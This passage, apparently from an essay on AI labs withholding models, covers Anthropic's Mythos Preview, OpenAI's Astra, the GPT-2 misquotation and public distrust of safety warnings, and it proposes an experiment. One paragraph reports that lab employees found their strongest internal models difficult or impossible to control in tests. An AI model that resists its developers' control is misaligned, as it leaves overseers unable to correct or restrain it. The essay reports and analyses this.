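Anthropic wrote that it would not make Mythos Preview "generally available", but a photo caption in Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) said the company had "deemed the model too dangerous to release". This paraphrase was fairer than it had been for GPT-2, because Anthropic had tested the abilities it was worried about and gave them as its main reason. The misquotation of OpenAI in 2019 matters more, because people who remember a confident declaration instead of OpenAI's doubts will think it was more wrong than it was.

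### Later warnings from the laboratories

OpenAI faced a similar decision that August, when it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public. OpenAI then settled on much the same arrangement as Anthropic. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said on 1 September that it would soon release Astra broadly, but would at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers.

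Companies also withhold models for less alarming reasons. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily but the company did not plan to release. Anthropic said it routinely trained exploratory models that it never meant to sell.

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported a more serious worry. According to more than two dozen sources, many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the companies had found these models difficult or impossible to control. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

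These doubts came from anonymous staff, some of whom feared that executives would put profits first, so they are harder to dismiss as a sales pitch than a company's announcement. But the story gave readers no test results, and in that respect it was closer to OpenAI's 2019 post than to the Mythos system card.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". In 2019 the danger was that outsiders would misuse GPT-2, and OpenAI could prevent that for a while by withholding the weights. Withholding a model does much less good if its developer cannot control it.

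### Did GPT-2 make later warnings harder to believe?

Some readers no longer took such warnings seriously. A commenter under Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) wondered whether companies could still get away with calling every major model too unsafe to release. Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, described a common view that Anthropic was crying wolf while also trying to sell shares. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, argued that repeated alarms had left the public unsure what to believe.

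It is hard to say how much of this distrust goes back to GPT-2. Jones's examples of failed predictions include Bill Gates on the end of spam and Elon Musk on landing people on Mars, so anyone tired of technology companies' promises had plenty of other reasons for doubt. Marcus was criticising language models before OpenAI withheld any from him. Willison knew how useful such a warning could be for publicity, but he believed this one after looking at the evidence.

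The people best placed to act took Anthropic seriously. Dozens of organisations used Mythos Preview on their own software within weeks, and the US government later treated its successors as a matter of national security. They had more evidence than newspaper readers did, including the model's results. If the memory of GPT-2 weakens warnings about new models, it probably does so mainly among people who follow AI closely enough to remember 2019 but cannot test the models themselves.

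To test whether this happens, researchers could give three randomly assigned groups of readers the same article about a newly withheld model. One group would also read that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 and that little harm followed, a second would read that the new model's developer was about to sell shares, and a third would get no extra information. If the GPT-2 group believed the warning less than the third group did, that would show that remembering GPT-2 makes readers more skeptical. Comparing the first two groups would show whether it does so more than ordinary suspicion of a company's motives.

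The researchers could then add test results to some of the articles to see whether good evidence restores belief. They could also tell half of the GPT-2 group that OpenAI had called its model too dangerous to release, and the other half that OpenAI had not been sure. Any difference between the two halves would measure the damage done by the misquotation.
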